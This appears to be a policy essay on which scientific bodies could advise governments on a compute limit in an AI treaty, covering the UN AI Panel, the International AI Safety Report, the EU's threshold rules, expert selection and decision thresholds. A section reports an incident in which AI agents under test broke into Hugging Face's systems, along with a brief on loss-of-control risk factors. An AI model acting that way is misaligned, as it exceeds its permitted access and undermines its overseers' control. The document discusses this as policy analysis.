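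Evidence could change governments' positions only on whether the harm is shared. An asbestos exporter can leave much of the damage to its customers, but a country that kept making CFCs would have thinned its own ozone layer too. If the United States and China came to believe that a very capable model could escape its developer's control, each would have a reason to restrain itself as well as its rival, whereas if they saw only a powerful weapon, each would want to restrain only its rival. A measurement team's tests for loss of control might therefore affect the negotiations more than its tests of hacking or weapons skills.

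The team could also copy the ozone technology panel. Its most useful finding in 1991 was that industry could stop using CFCs sooner than governments had planned. AI scientists could measure how much useful work smaller or specialised models can do in medicine, engineering and software, and publish the results alongside their findings on the dangers. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP could do nine-tenths of what hospitals wanted, a government would find a low cap much easier to defend at home.

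## Which scientific bodies already assess AI for governments?

Several expert groups already assess AI for governments, but only the European Union has linked a standing group of scientists to a compute threshold. The other groups describe the technology in general or, in California's case, review the definitions in one law. None advises on a treaty limit.

| Body | Who chooses the experts | What it produces | Power over a compute threshold |
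|---|---|---|---|
| UN AI Panel | The UN General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | A yearly report and shorter briefs | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Its chair leads the writers; governments nominate an advisory panel | A yearly report and shorter updates | None |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Advice, and alerts about particular models | Can prompt action on a model below the threshold; the Commission changes the number |
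| California Department of Technology | No separate panel | Yearly recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027 | Recommends; the legislature decides |

### How the UN chose forty experts

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus on *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which covers the UN AI Panel and a yearly conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel supplies evidence for discussion at the Dialogue, but neither can make rules.

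Anyone could apply to join the Panel during five weeks that autumn, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did. The secretary-general, António Guterres, then put forward 40 names. The United Nations' *FAQ* says that expertise came first, followed by a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, and that governments' nominations were also considered. The Panel has 19 women and 21 men. No country has more than two members, and the United States and China have two each. Members serve for three years as individuals and promise not to take instructions from any government.

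The Assembly would normally have approved such a list without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for one. The list passed 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing his links to a Russian state-owned bank. China's delegate asked the Panel to focus on helping poorer countries develop their own expertise.

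The two governments that matter most to a compute treaty therefore started out on opposite sides. The United States objected to the whole institution, so choosing better members would probably not have changed its position.

The Panel reviews existing research and does not test AI models itself. It must write one report a year, may issue briefs on subjects it considers urgent, and can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its reports have to be "policy-relevant" but not prescriptive. For example, the Panel could report how likely a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is to break into a well-defended network and how much a lower compute cap would reduce the risk, but it could not tell governments to lower the cap to 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

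The Panel applies the rule rather loosely. In its first report, it says that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems, and that the arrival of AI agents "demands action". Such broad advice offends few governments. A specific number that would stop a company's training run would be much harder to present as a neutral finding.

The founding resolution also keeps the Panel out of military matters, and the Panel has taken this to exclude some risks from chemical and biological technology. A compute treaty would have to cover armies as well as companies. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because compute should relate to ability in much the same way in civilian and military models. But the Panel could not examine a defence ministry's model that did far better than expected from its training compute, and the other side in a treaty would most want that kind of model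 explained.

### What the Panel found about measurement

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, about four months after its first meeting. Its members had met in person once, for three days, and more than 60 times online.

The report describes an "evidence dilemma". Officials need evidence before they make important decisions about AI, but by the time it exists, it may be too late to act. This is a reason to decide in advance how to respond to a worrying test result, so that officials don't lose more months arguing about it. The report doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Its mandate probably prevents it from doing so, because the answer depends on how a government weighs false alarms against missed dangers.

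Several problems the report lists would directly affect a compute estimate. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and they design most of the safety tests. Government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The Panel calls the institutions that could provide independent assessments "embryonic".

Memorisation is another problem, and unlike most testing errors, it makes a model look more capable than it is. A model can pass a test without having the skill if the answers were in its training data. If the measurement team used a public test, it might conclude that 10^23 FLOP was enough to produce a dangerous ability when the model had only reproduced a memorised solution. The usual defence is to keep the questions private, but governments in a treaty would then have to accept results from tests they had never read, unless a few of their own scientists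 could see them.

Tests also quickly stop being useful as AI systems approach the maximum score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Panel notes that test developers are moving to realistic tasks in working computer systems, which stay useful for longer but cost much more to build; few organisations have paid for them.

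The Panel also recommends tracking how models behave after release through incident reports and anonymous usage data. For a treaty, this would be a useful check on earlier estimates. If testers had said that models of a certain size couldn't help with a kind of cyberattack, and police then found such a model being used in one, the testers would know their tests were too weak. The check fails for models that anyone can download, because their makers can't see what users do with them.

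The Panel reports that AI is gradually reducing the expertise needed to carry out an attack with biological weapons, but that the size of the danger and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic are poorly understood. Officials who wanted to base a compute limit mainly on this risk would find little support for any particular number.

Knowledge of AI is also spread very unevenly. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. The Panel says that most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the staff to assess the most advanced models. In a treaty council of fifteen states, perhaps two or three could check the measurement team's work themselves. The rest would have to rely on someone they trusted, and a panel with members from every region could earn that trust more easily than an American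 or Chinese laboratory.

### Doubts about independence

A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that readers couldn't tell how the Panel had reached its conclusions. The report doesn't explain how the members chose topics, weighed evidence or handled disagreements. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, so she doesn't oppose the idea of having one.

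The governments that created the UN AI Panel are partly at fault. Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains that the governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution instead. Governments set the climate panel's rules of procedure, but the AI Panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write their own while also producing reports. Britain asked for published procedures on the day the Assembly appointed the Panel's members.

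The complaint about disagreement matters most for a compute limit. The Panel's job includes recording where scientists disagree, but the preliminary report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. That may be enough for a general survey. But if 40 experts estimated the yearly gain in efficiency, and 25 said threefold and 15 said tenfold, a report of a broad consensus around fourfold or fivefold would hide that the 15 expected a tenfold safety margin to last only a year.

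Tucker and colleagues also point out that the Panel warns against relying on developers' own assessments and then relies on them. Its figures for progress come largely from benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly AI agents are becoming able to complete longer tasks. This criticism is fair, but the Panel had few alternatives, since it can't demand access to models. It could have said which figures came from developers, which from outside testers such as METR, and how much confidence it had in each.

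Four of the panel's 40 members have their main job at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. CTV News names two of them: Joëlle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a scientist at a Microsoft laboratory that applies AI to health and humanitarian work. Four members can't control the panel, and people who work on advanced models know things that academics don't. But if the panel advised on a compute limit, a Google employee would be helping to estimate how much training Google could do.

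Members have to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might cause a conflict. Tucker and colleagues object that the preliminary report contains no such declarations, so outsiders can't judge whether a member should have stayed out of a discussion.

Funding is another difficulty. The resolution asked the UN to support the Panel "within existing resources", but the UN was close to running out of cash. Guterres, reminded of that wording by a journalist at a press conference, replied that he had no doubt funding could be found. The preliminary report acknowledges support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but doesn't state how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues say this isn't evidence that donors influenced the Panel, and suggest pooling donations so that nobody can connect a donor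 with a particular finding.

Criticism sharpened in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies whose systems it assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. But if the Panel had published declarations of interest, it could have explained such ties at the outset. Any finding it makes about either company will now face suspicion.

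The Panel's independence from governments is better established. The UN says the Panel's findings need no UN review or approval. The staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content. One weak point is that a UN office with its own technology policy agenda coordinates the secretariat, although Oweke says governments had not wanted to give the office that role.

### A brief on one incident

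The Panel has also shown it can work quickly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. On 21 September the Panel released an unedited brief on the incident so that world leaders could have it during their annual meeting in New York.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the statement the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued with the brief, lists three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its developers didn't intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The Panel found all three in this case. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not take the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable. The statement separates what happened from what might happen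 with more capable agents, and a measurement team could usefully do the same when reporting a bad test result.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, replied that the Panel had blamed the model for the company's failures. In their view, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and secured their environment poorly. They argued that the result was therefore predictable and that ordinary liability law could deal with it. They also criticised the brief for describing agents as if they had human motives, as when it says that some "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward.

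They are right about some of the language, though the brief explains that words such as "goal" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour. The Panel also says the immediate lesson is that someone neglected basic cybersecurity. The real dispute is about the remedy, which affects the case for compute limits. If such incidents come mainly from careless companies, governments should regulate how companies test and secure their models, and a cap on training compute would be poorly targeted. If more capable agents will get around even careful security, a cap makes more sense. This incident can't settle the question, because the security was poor and the agents were also capable.

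Tucker and colleagues ask why the Panel picked this incident for its first brief. They had earlier asked why its report gave so much attention to the most advanced models, and they note that these priorities match the research interests of some prominent members. Oweke adds that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. A treaty body would face a similar problem, because whoever decides which abilities to test for also influences where the limit is set. For example, a team that never tested for skill in persuasion would never recommend a lower limit because of it.

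### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* began with the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead it, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the staff. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second and latest edition, published in February 2026.

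Over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU and the UN, nominate members of an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts of the report, but the writers have the final say over its content. Governments don't approve the text or its summary, so delegates can't remove sentences their governments find awkward. The drawback is that governments haven't committed themselves to anything in the report. The United States took part in the first edition but did not back the second.

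The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well the known safeguards work. It makes no policy recommendations and has no power over any threshold. A treaty team would need figures like its estimate that efficiency improves by a factor of two to six each year, but that range is too wide to use for setting a cap.

The first edition also showed how fast such a document can become outdated. The writers finished it on 5 December 2024. Before it was published at the end of January, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done far better than earlier models on tests of difficult problems in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning, so Bengio had to add a note to the report. The team later began publishing shorter updates between editions and released two, in October and November 2025.

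Bengio, who heads the nonprofit laboratory LawZero, now also co-chairs the UN AI Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*). The Panel's preliminary report cites the *International AI Safety Report* as evidence on several points, so officials should not count a conclusion found in both as two independent opinions. Many of the other authors are different, but both reports draw on much the same research.

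Neither group tests models. The government institutes that do belong to a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. An article in Tech Policy Press calls it one of the most tangible results of the AI summits. Its members have staff, computing power and some experience with joint testing. China isn't a member, so half of the evidence for an agreement between Washington and Beijing would have to come from outside the network.

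### How the EU links scientists to a threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators can't easily measure these capabilities, so Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power long before they use it, so the Commission should often hear about a model before its training ends.

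The Act allows for the presumption to be wrong in either direction. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception, perhaps because it is large but good at only a few things. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on its size, training data, test results, independence, access to tools, and how many people and businesses use it.

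The scientific panel's main power concerns models below the threshold. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it should count as a systemic risk, it can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert", which must describe the facts and give reasons. The Commission appoints the panel's members, and in 2025 it invited applications for up to 60 places with renewable two-year terms. Members must be independent of companies that supply AI, and each publishes a declaration of interests.

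Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, partly by having it imitate a much larger one. The model is under the threshold, so the company has nothing to report. The panel notices that the model is as good at finding software flaws as models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from the company if it explains why it needs them, but it can't demand them itself. The panel then issues its alert, and the AI Office informs a board of national governments.

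The Commission may now test the model itself or appoint members of the panel to do so. It can request access through the model's ordinary interface or even to its source code. If the evidence supports the alert, the Commission can classify the model as a systemic risk, which brings the same duties as crossing the 10^25 threshold. In a serious case it can order the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also take no action, since an alert only obliges it to consider what the scientists have written.

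Changing the threshold is a separate process. The Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware, after consulting experts from the member states. Once the Commission adopts a change, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. They can reject the new figure but not rewrite it. If neither objects, it becomes law.

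The change therefore takes effect unless a majority of all members of the Parliament or a large majority of governments in the Council votes to block it. Under MIRI's *Tentative Draft*, by contrast, an emergency change to the limit lapses after thirty days unless the council votes for it. The European rule would suit a compute cap better in one respect, because a divided council would leave the stricter limit in place. But that limit would have to take effect immediately, whereas a new figure in the EU takes effect only after an objection period of three to six months.

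The panel advises on how to classify models and helps to develop tests, but its scientists have no formal vote on the threshold. The Commission is supposed to consult researchers, industry and the public when it adjusts the threshold. Erben and colleagues, who wrote a study for the Commission's research centre, have given the most detailed advice so far from outside the panel. They recommended 10^26, but the threshold in the Act is still 10^25.

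The system is also new. Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the rules on alerts, testing and orders began to apply only on 2 August 2026. Since that day the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The alert system has not run long enough to show whether the Commission will act on an alert that a large company disputes.

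Even if it works well, the system covers less than a treaty would. The Act mostly concerns models that companies offer to customers in the EU, and it exempts models used only for military purposes. It might not cover a developer that kept its most dangerous model for internal use, but a treaty cap on training would.

### California's yearly review

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its drafters expected this figure to become outdated, so the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" (one with yearly revenue above $500 million). The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

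The department must review recent evidence, consult academics, companies, open-source developers and public bodies, and take account of thresholds in federal law and international standards. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check it. These questions are also useful for a treaty team. For example, a limit that weighted every stage of training by its effect on the model's ability might be more accurate than a plain count of operations, but it would be harder for inspectors to verify.

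The law aims to keep its definitions focused on the most advanced models, and doesn't require the department to determine how much compute makes a model dangerous. As companies use more compute, the department may well recommend a higher threshold. The law creates no scientific panel to do the work, and only the legislature can change the definitions. The annual deadline is useful because the department has to report even if nobody has complained, whereas no rule requires the IAEA to reconsider its figure of 8 kg of plutonium.

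### Could any of them advise on a treaty limit?

The UN AI Panel has the strongest claim to speak to every country, and it says in its preliminary report that it "stands ready" to take on new tasks from member states. It could review the measurement team's methods, publish the range of estimates and explain them to governments without their own experts. It would first need published rules for handling disagreement and conflicts of interest, confidential access to test results, and either a change to its non-military mandate or an agreement that another body would handle military models. Even then, a yearly report would be too slow for the limit itself, so the Panel would have to use its power to issue briefs.

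American opposition is a bigger obstacle. The United States might accept a scientific panel set up under a treaty it had negotiated more readily than one it had voted against. The Panel's two American members serve as individuals, so their agreement with a finding would not commit their government.

The *International AI Safety Report* would be easier to adapt because no treaty or resolution fixes its procedures. Its writers could produce a short update on one question, such as how much compute a given skill now requires, and governments can already comment through its advisory panel. But the writers would be summarising published studies, and the most important figures on training compute and efficiency are not public, so they would need access to confidential data. They would also need a formal request from the treaty's members, to give those governments a reason to respond.

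The testing institutes have the skills that the two report-writing groups lack. If China took part and the institutes had a legal right to see models, they could do much of the measuring or repeat the treaty agency's tests. But the institutes belong to governments, so they would be poor judges of whether their own country's limit was too strict.

The EU's panel would serve a treaty better as a model than as its adviser, because the Commission appoints it, European law defines its work, and neither the United States nor China would let it advise on their training runs. A treaty could copy the panel's right to raise an alert without permission from the official who decides. Under MIRI's *Tentative Draft*, sending alerts to the council as well as the director-general would prevent the director-general from suppressing a warning, but would not change who makes the decision.

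The treaty's members would have to start early whichever body they chose. The UN AI Panel took ten months to get from its founding resolution to its first report, even though it didn't have to test models or protect secrets.

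## Who should choose the experts, and how far should their advice bind?

Better measurement alone can't determine where to set a compute limit, because that also depends on how harmful it would be to set the limit too low or too high.

### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability that the present limit permits a catastrophe, c the cost of tightening it needlessly, and L the loss if governments don't tighten it when they should have. The expected cost of tightening is (1 − p) × c, and the expected cost of leaving the limit alone is p × L. Tightening is therefore the better choice when:

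p > c / (c + L)

L includes only the loss that tightening the cap would prevent, minus any loss that tightening would cause. If a lower cap would prevent only half the harm, L is roughly half as large.

Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient who may be ill. *The threshold model revisited* traces it to two physicians, Pauker and Kassirer. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) apply it to surgery for suspected ovarian cancer. They score the harm of a needless operation as 5 and the benefit of a necessary one as 80, so surgeons should operate when the probability of cancer exceeds 5 / (5 + 80), or 6%. A threshold of 31% would give the fewest wrong classifications, but it treats a missed cancer as no worse than a needless operation and would miss 12% of cancers instead of 2%.

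Suppose that a treaty's council is considering whether to lower the cap from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and that the scientists estimate p at 5%. Two governments accept this estimate and agree about the experiments behind it. One, worried about losing control of AI, thinks that needless tightening would cost $200 billion and that a catastrophe would cost $20 trillion. Its threshold is 0.2 / (0.2 + 20), or about 1%, so it votes to tighten. The other considers large models essential to its defence. It puts the same two costs at $2 trillion and $10 trillion, which gives a threshold of about 17%, so it votes against.

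More research might not change either vote. If the scientists' range for p were 3% to 10%, narrowing it would not change the vote of a government with a threshold of 1% or 17%, but it could decide the vote of one with a threshold of 5%.

Economists can estimate part of c, such as lost sales, but no experiment can show how much a delayed medicine matters compared with a military advantage. The same is true of L, especially when many of the people at risk live in countries that have no vote.

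The rule also becomes hard to use if the catastrophe is human extinction, which is what the drafters of these treaties fear. L is then so large that the threshold falls almost to zero, and the rule seems to favour tightening the cap until nobody may train anything. But tightening carries risks too, because a lower cap might drive a major country out of the treaty. Suppose that a lower cap would cut the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 2% if everyone stayed, but that there was a 10% chance of a major country leaving, which would raise the risk to 40%. The overall risk would then be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40%, or 5.8%, slightly higher than if the cap had been left alone. AI scientists could estimate the 5% and the 2%, but they have no special knowledge of whether a country would leave.

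### Can scientists leave values out?

Ideally, scientists would supply p and governments would supply c and L. Philosophers have debated since the mid-twentieth century whether scientists can limit themselves to supplying p.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid making value judgments in their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on the harm a mistake would do. We want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

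Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. In his example, a doctor inoculating children with a batch of polio vaccine needs more certainty that it is safe than a vet inoculating pet monkeys, so no single verdict suits both. If the scientist gives them the probability that the batch contains no live virus, each can decide whether to use it. A compute estimate would also have several users with different concerns, which is a good reason to report a probability such as "5%" rather than a verdict such as "dangerous".

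Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that 5% is the right figure. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he conceded that the difficulties with his view might be fatal.

The problem arises even in simple tests. If a model fails all 40 attempts at a task, its true success rate could be as high as 7% at the usual 95% level of confidence, or 11% at 99%, so a team that reports only one of these figures has already decided how cautious to be.

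Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that such choices begin long before anyone draws a conclusion. Her main example is a 1978 study by Dow Chemical of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Regulators relied heavily on the study. Dow's own scientists first counted the tumours on slides of rat liver. An expert working for the US Environmental Protection Agency recounted the same slides in 1980, and seven pathologists did so again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Each count was different. When the seven pathologists couldn't agree on a slide, they voted, and they described four votes out of seven as a consensus. Maine relaxed its rules after the third count.

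Dioxin looks more dangerous if a pathologist counts every doubtful growth as cancer rather than as harmless. People who grade AI tests face similar choices. If an AI agent breaks into a practice network but then copies the wrong file, for example, the grader has to decide whether that counts as a success.

Hiding the source of each sample can prevent some bias. Graders could mark an AI agent's attempts without knowing which company made the agent or how much compute was used to train it. Douglas supports this practice but notes that it couldn't fully work for the rats, because the highest doses caused other liver damage that pathologists recognised. Graders might likewise recognise a leading model by its style.

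Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. One reason is that advisers must express their beliefs in a form officials can use. On the climate panel's scale, a scientist who thinks the chance of a disaster is between 8% and 12% has to choose between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and may reasonably consider which error would do more harm.

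According to *Making Uncertainties Explicit*, Jeffrey's ideal may still be achievable in fields where the choice of method adds little uncertainty and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate the figures. Compute estimates don't meet the first condition, since published values for the yearly gain in efficiency depend heavily on which models the researchers studied. They probably wouldn't meet the second either, because so much money and power are at stake.

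But scientists can benefit from pursuing an ideal even if they fall short of it. In *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant*, Gundersen interviewed climate scientists who had written IPCC reports and still considered value-free advice the right aim. A compute team could get closer to that aim by listing its main judgement calls and repeating the calculation with each one reversed. If p is 3% when graders count doubtful attempts as failures and 8% when they count them as successes, officials should see both figures. This would also satisfy much of Rudner's demand that scientists state their value judgements precisely instead of making them unconsciously.

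### What would make the advice legitimate?

The advice will still contain some value judgements, so governments will want to know who made them. Two well-known accounts of legitimacy suggest other questions they should ask.

David Cash and his colleagues studied how science influences decisions about the environment. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), they argue that scientific work is more likely to be effective when it is salient, credible and legitimate at once. Salient work answers a question that decision-makers have, in time for them to use the answer. Credible work meets scientific standards. Work is legitimate when the people affected think the scientists treated their interests and views fairly.

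A compute estimate could have two of these qualities and lack the third. If an American laboratory ran an excellent test the week before a vote, the result would be credible and salient, but China might not consider it legitimate. A yearly UN report could be credible and legitimate but not salient, because it arrived ten months after the decision. Improving one quality can also damage another. Adding members from thirty countries might make a panel fairer but slower to agree.

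In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane distinguish between an institution having the right to make rules and being widely believed to have it. An agency's popularity therefore does not show whether it deserves its power.

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane's "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" argues that an international institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states to be legitimate. It must also avoid taking part in serious injustice, do more good than any realistic alternative, and broadly do what it claims to do. Finally, it must give outsiders enough reliable information to judge it and to challenge the terms on which it is held accountable.

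MIRI's drafts would have most trouble with the last requirement. A director-general who stopped training runs because of secret tests might be right every time, but outsiders would have no way of knowing. Independent review would partly solve this problem. Buchanan and Keohane's emphasis on democratic states is awkward for a compute treaty, which would need China's consent to work, whatever moral weight that consent carries.

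Experts on AI have also given their own views on who should set limits. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 379 specialists to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. These were their average ratings on who should set thresholds:

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
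|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The respondents worried a great deal about conflicts of interest (1.54) and companies playing down risks (1.44), but still wanted companies to contribute (1.12). These views are compatible if companies supply evidence and other people judge it.

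The survey also suggests that the choice of panel members could affect the result. Respondents outside the private sector tended to agree that compute thresholds should identify models for closer scrutiny (0.79), while those in the private sector were close to neutral (−0.17). Few respondents worked in the private sector, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The results are weaker evidence about a treaty. The survey defined a threshold as a point above which developers must take extra precautions, a much milder measure than a ban. Of the respondents who gave their country, almost a third lived in the United States, and more than 60% lived in the United States, Britain or France. Even among these experts, support for having compute thresholds at all was lukewarm (0.28), and few statements divided them more.

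### Four ways to choose the experts

| Who appoints | Expertise | Independence from companies | Independence from states | Voice of countries without frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deciding official | Good, if the official wants frank advice | Depends on the rules | Moderate | Depends on the official |
| States | Uneven | Varies by country | Weak | Strong, if every region has seats |
| Scientific academies | Good, but thin on the latest methods | Fairly strong | Varies by country | Weak, unless the rules reserve seats |
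| A mixture | Good | Depends on the rules | Fairly strong | Strong, if states approve the whole list |

A director-general can appoint people quickly and knows which skills the agency lacks. She may also choose people who disagree with her, as the WHO's mpox committee disagreed with its director-general. But under MIRI's drafts, independent scientists would be most useful as a check on the director-general, so she should not select them or decide whether they stay.

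Governments have more reason to accept the experts' results when states appoint the experts. At the International Civil Aviation Organization, a council of 36 states appoints the technical commission that oversees its working groups. But experts appointed this way may defend their governments' positions, as the seismologists did in 1959. Governments with little AI expertise may also have trouble finding candidates and could send diplomats instead.

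Scientific academies are societies of leading researchers who elect new members, so they are used to judging scientific merit. They have also worked across political divides. In 1981 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences began regular talks on arms control with Soviet scientists. In 2010 the UN and the IPCC asked a council of academies to review the IPCC's procedures after critics found errors in one of its reports.

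Academies have two weaknesses in choosing experts for a compute treaty. They tend to elect people late in their careers, while many of the people who know how to train a frontier model are young and work for companies. Some are also less independent of their governments than others. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state institution, so an American government might see little difference between its nominees and the Chinese government's.

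Each of these methods gives one group too much control, which is the main argument for dividing the job of choosing experts. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed one way to do this in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, a few months before the UN created its panel. Anyone could nominate candidates. The secretary-general would choose 15 to 20 experts, and an elected council of 40 states would approve the list. The council would reserve some seats for each region and, by custom, include the leading AI countries.

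Neither this plan nor the simpler one the UN adopted stops a powerful country from rejecting the entire panel, as the United States did.

A treaty could give reluctant governments a limited veto over individual candidates, as commercial arbitration sometimes does. Academies might nominate 60 scientists for 15 places. If each of the 15 council members could strike out two names, at least 30 candidates would remain, and the academies could fill the places by lot or by region. The United States and China could each exclude the people they trusted least, but neither could fill the panel with its own choices. Governments might strike the most outspoken scientists and leave a timid group, so the academies should publish who struck whom.

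Countries without frontier AI need more than a few of the expert seats. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) contrasts a UN panel drawn from every region with a G7 summit where heads of state sat with technology executives. A catastrophe would affect people in countries without frontier AI too, and so would a cap that kept useful medical models from them, so their governments may have different values for both c and L.

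But most experts on training large models come from a few countries, so a small technical team can't represent the whole world. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) proposes two bodies. Under this plan, as described in *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, the UN would build consensus among governments on broad questions about AI, and a smaller group of experts would report faster on extreme risks. In a compute treaty, a small team could estimate p every few months, and a larger panel with members from all regions could check its methods and explain its findings to governments. The larger panel shouldn't be able to delay the estimate.

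### Interests, money and dissent

The experts should declare their interests before they start work. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, while the WHO discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its declarations confidential and has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend detailed public declarations for the UN AI Panel, and the case for them is stronger for scientists whose advice could stop a company's training run. The declarations should cover shares, consulting fees, research grants and the free computing time that many academics receive from AI companies.

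Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Tucker and colleagues also want a standing committee with rules on when a member must withdraw. In medicine, an expert with ties to one drug company can leave the room while colleagues discuss its product. Withdrawal works less well for a compute cap, because the cap affects every large developer. AI company staff should therefore give evidence and answer questions but take no part in the final estimate.

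Morse and colleagues would similarly bar people who currently work for a company or government, or who earn significant consulting fees from one. Their main committee would consult a council of industry representatives at least three times a year, and each working group of 15 to 20 experts could include up to three with ties to industry.

This rule allows former company employees to serve, but they may still own shares worth far more than their salaries. They should have to sell the shares or take no part in the estimate. Members might also hope for a job at a company they are assessing. A treaty could forbid them to take one for a year or two afterwards, but it would have to provide enough pay to make that bearable. On the other hand, a literal ban on government employees would exclude professors at state universities, including most academics in China and many in Europe. The ban should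 cover only people who take instructions from a ministry.

Donors can influence a panel by deciding what to fund. Tucker and colleagues want pooled contributions and a clear separation between the scientists and any office with its own policy agenda. A treaty could go further by fixing each member's payment for several years and keeping a year's budget in reserve. The scientists could then keep working if a major government stopped paying after an unwelcome result, as the United States did with the WHO in 2020.

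The panel also needs a way to publish disagreement instead of averaging its members' views. Officials would learn most from each side's reasons, which might come down to a single disputed test that the team could repeat within a month. Morse and colleagues recommend that reports include every credible position. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* defends cautious wording on philosophical grounds where an unqualified claim would depend on standards the audience doesn't share.

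If panel members sign their opinions, readers can look for signs of bias, but a scientist who contradicts her own government may be punished at home. The panel could publish the individual estimates and arguments without names, and give the names only to the committee that handles conflicts of interest. This would make members somewhat less accountable, but if they had to sign, the panel might never hear from the scientists whose disagreement would be most informative.

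### How far should the advice bind?

Suppose the panel advises lowering the cap from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and six of the council's 15 members agree while nine oppose it. Whether the cap is lowered depends on how binding the treaty makes the panel's advice.

| Force of the advice | What happens to the cap |
|---|---|
| Advice only | It stays at 10^24, and the council need not say why |
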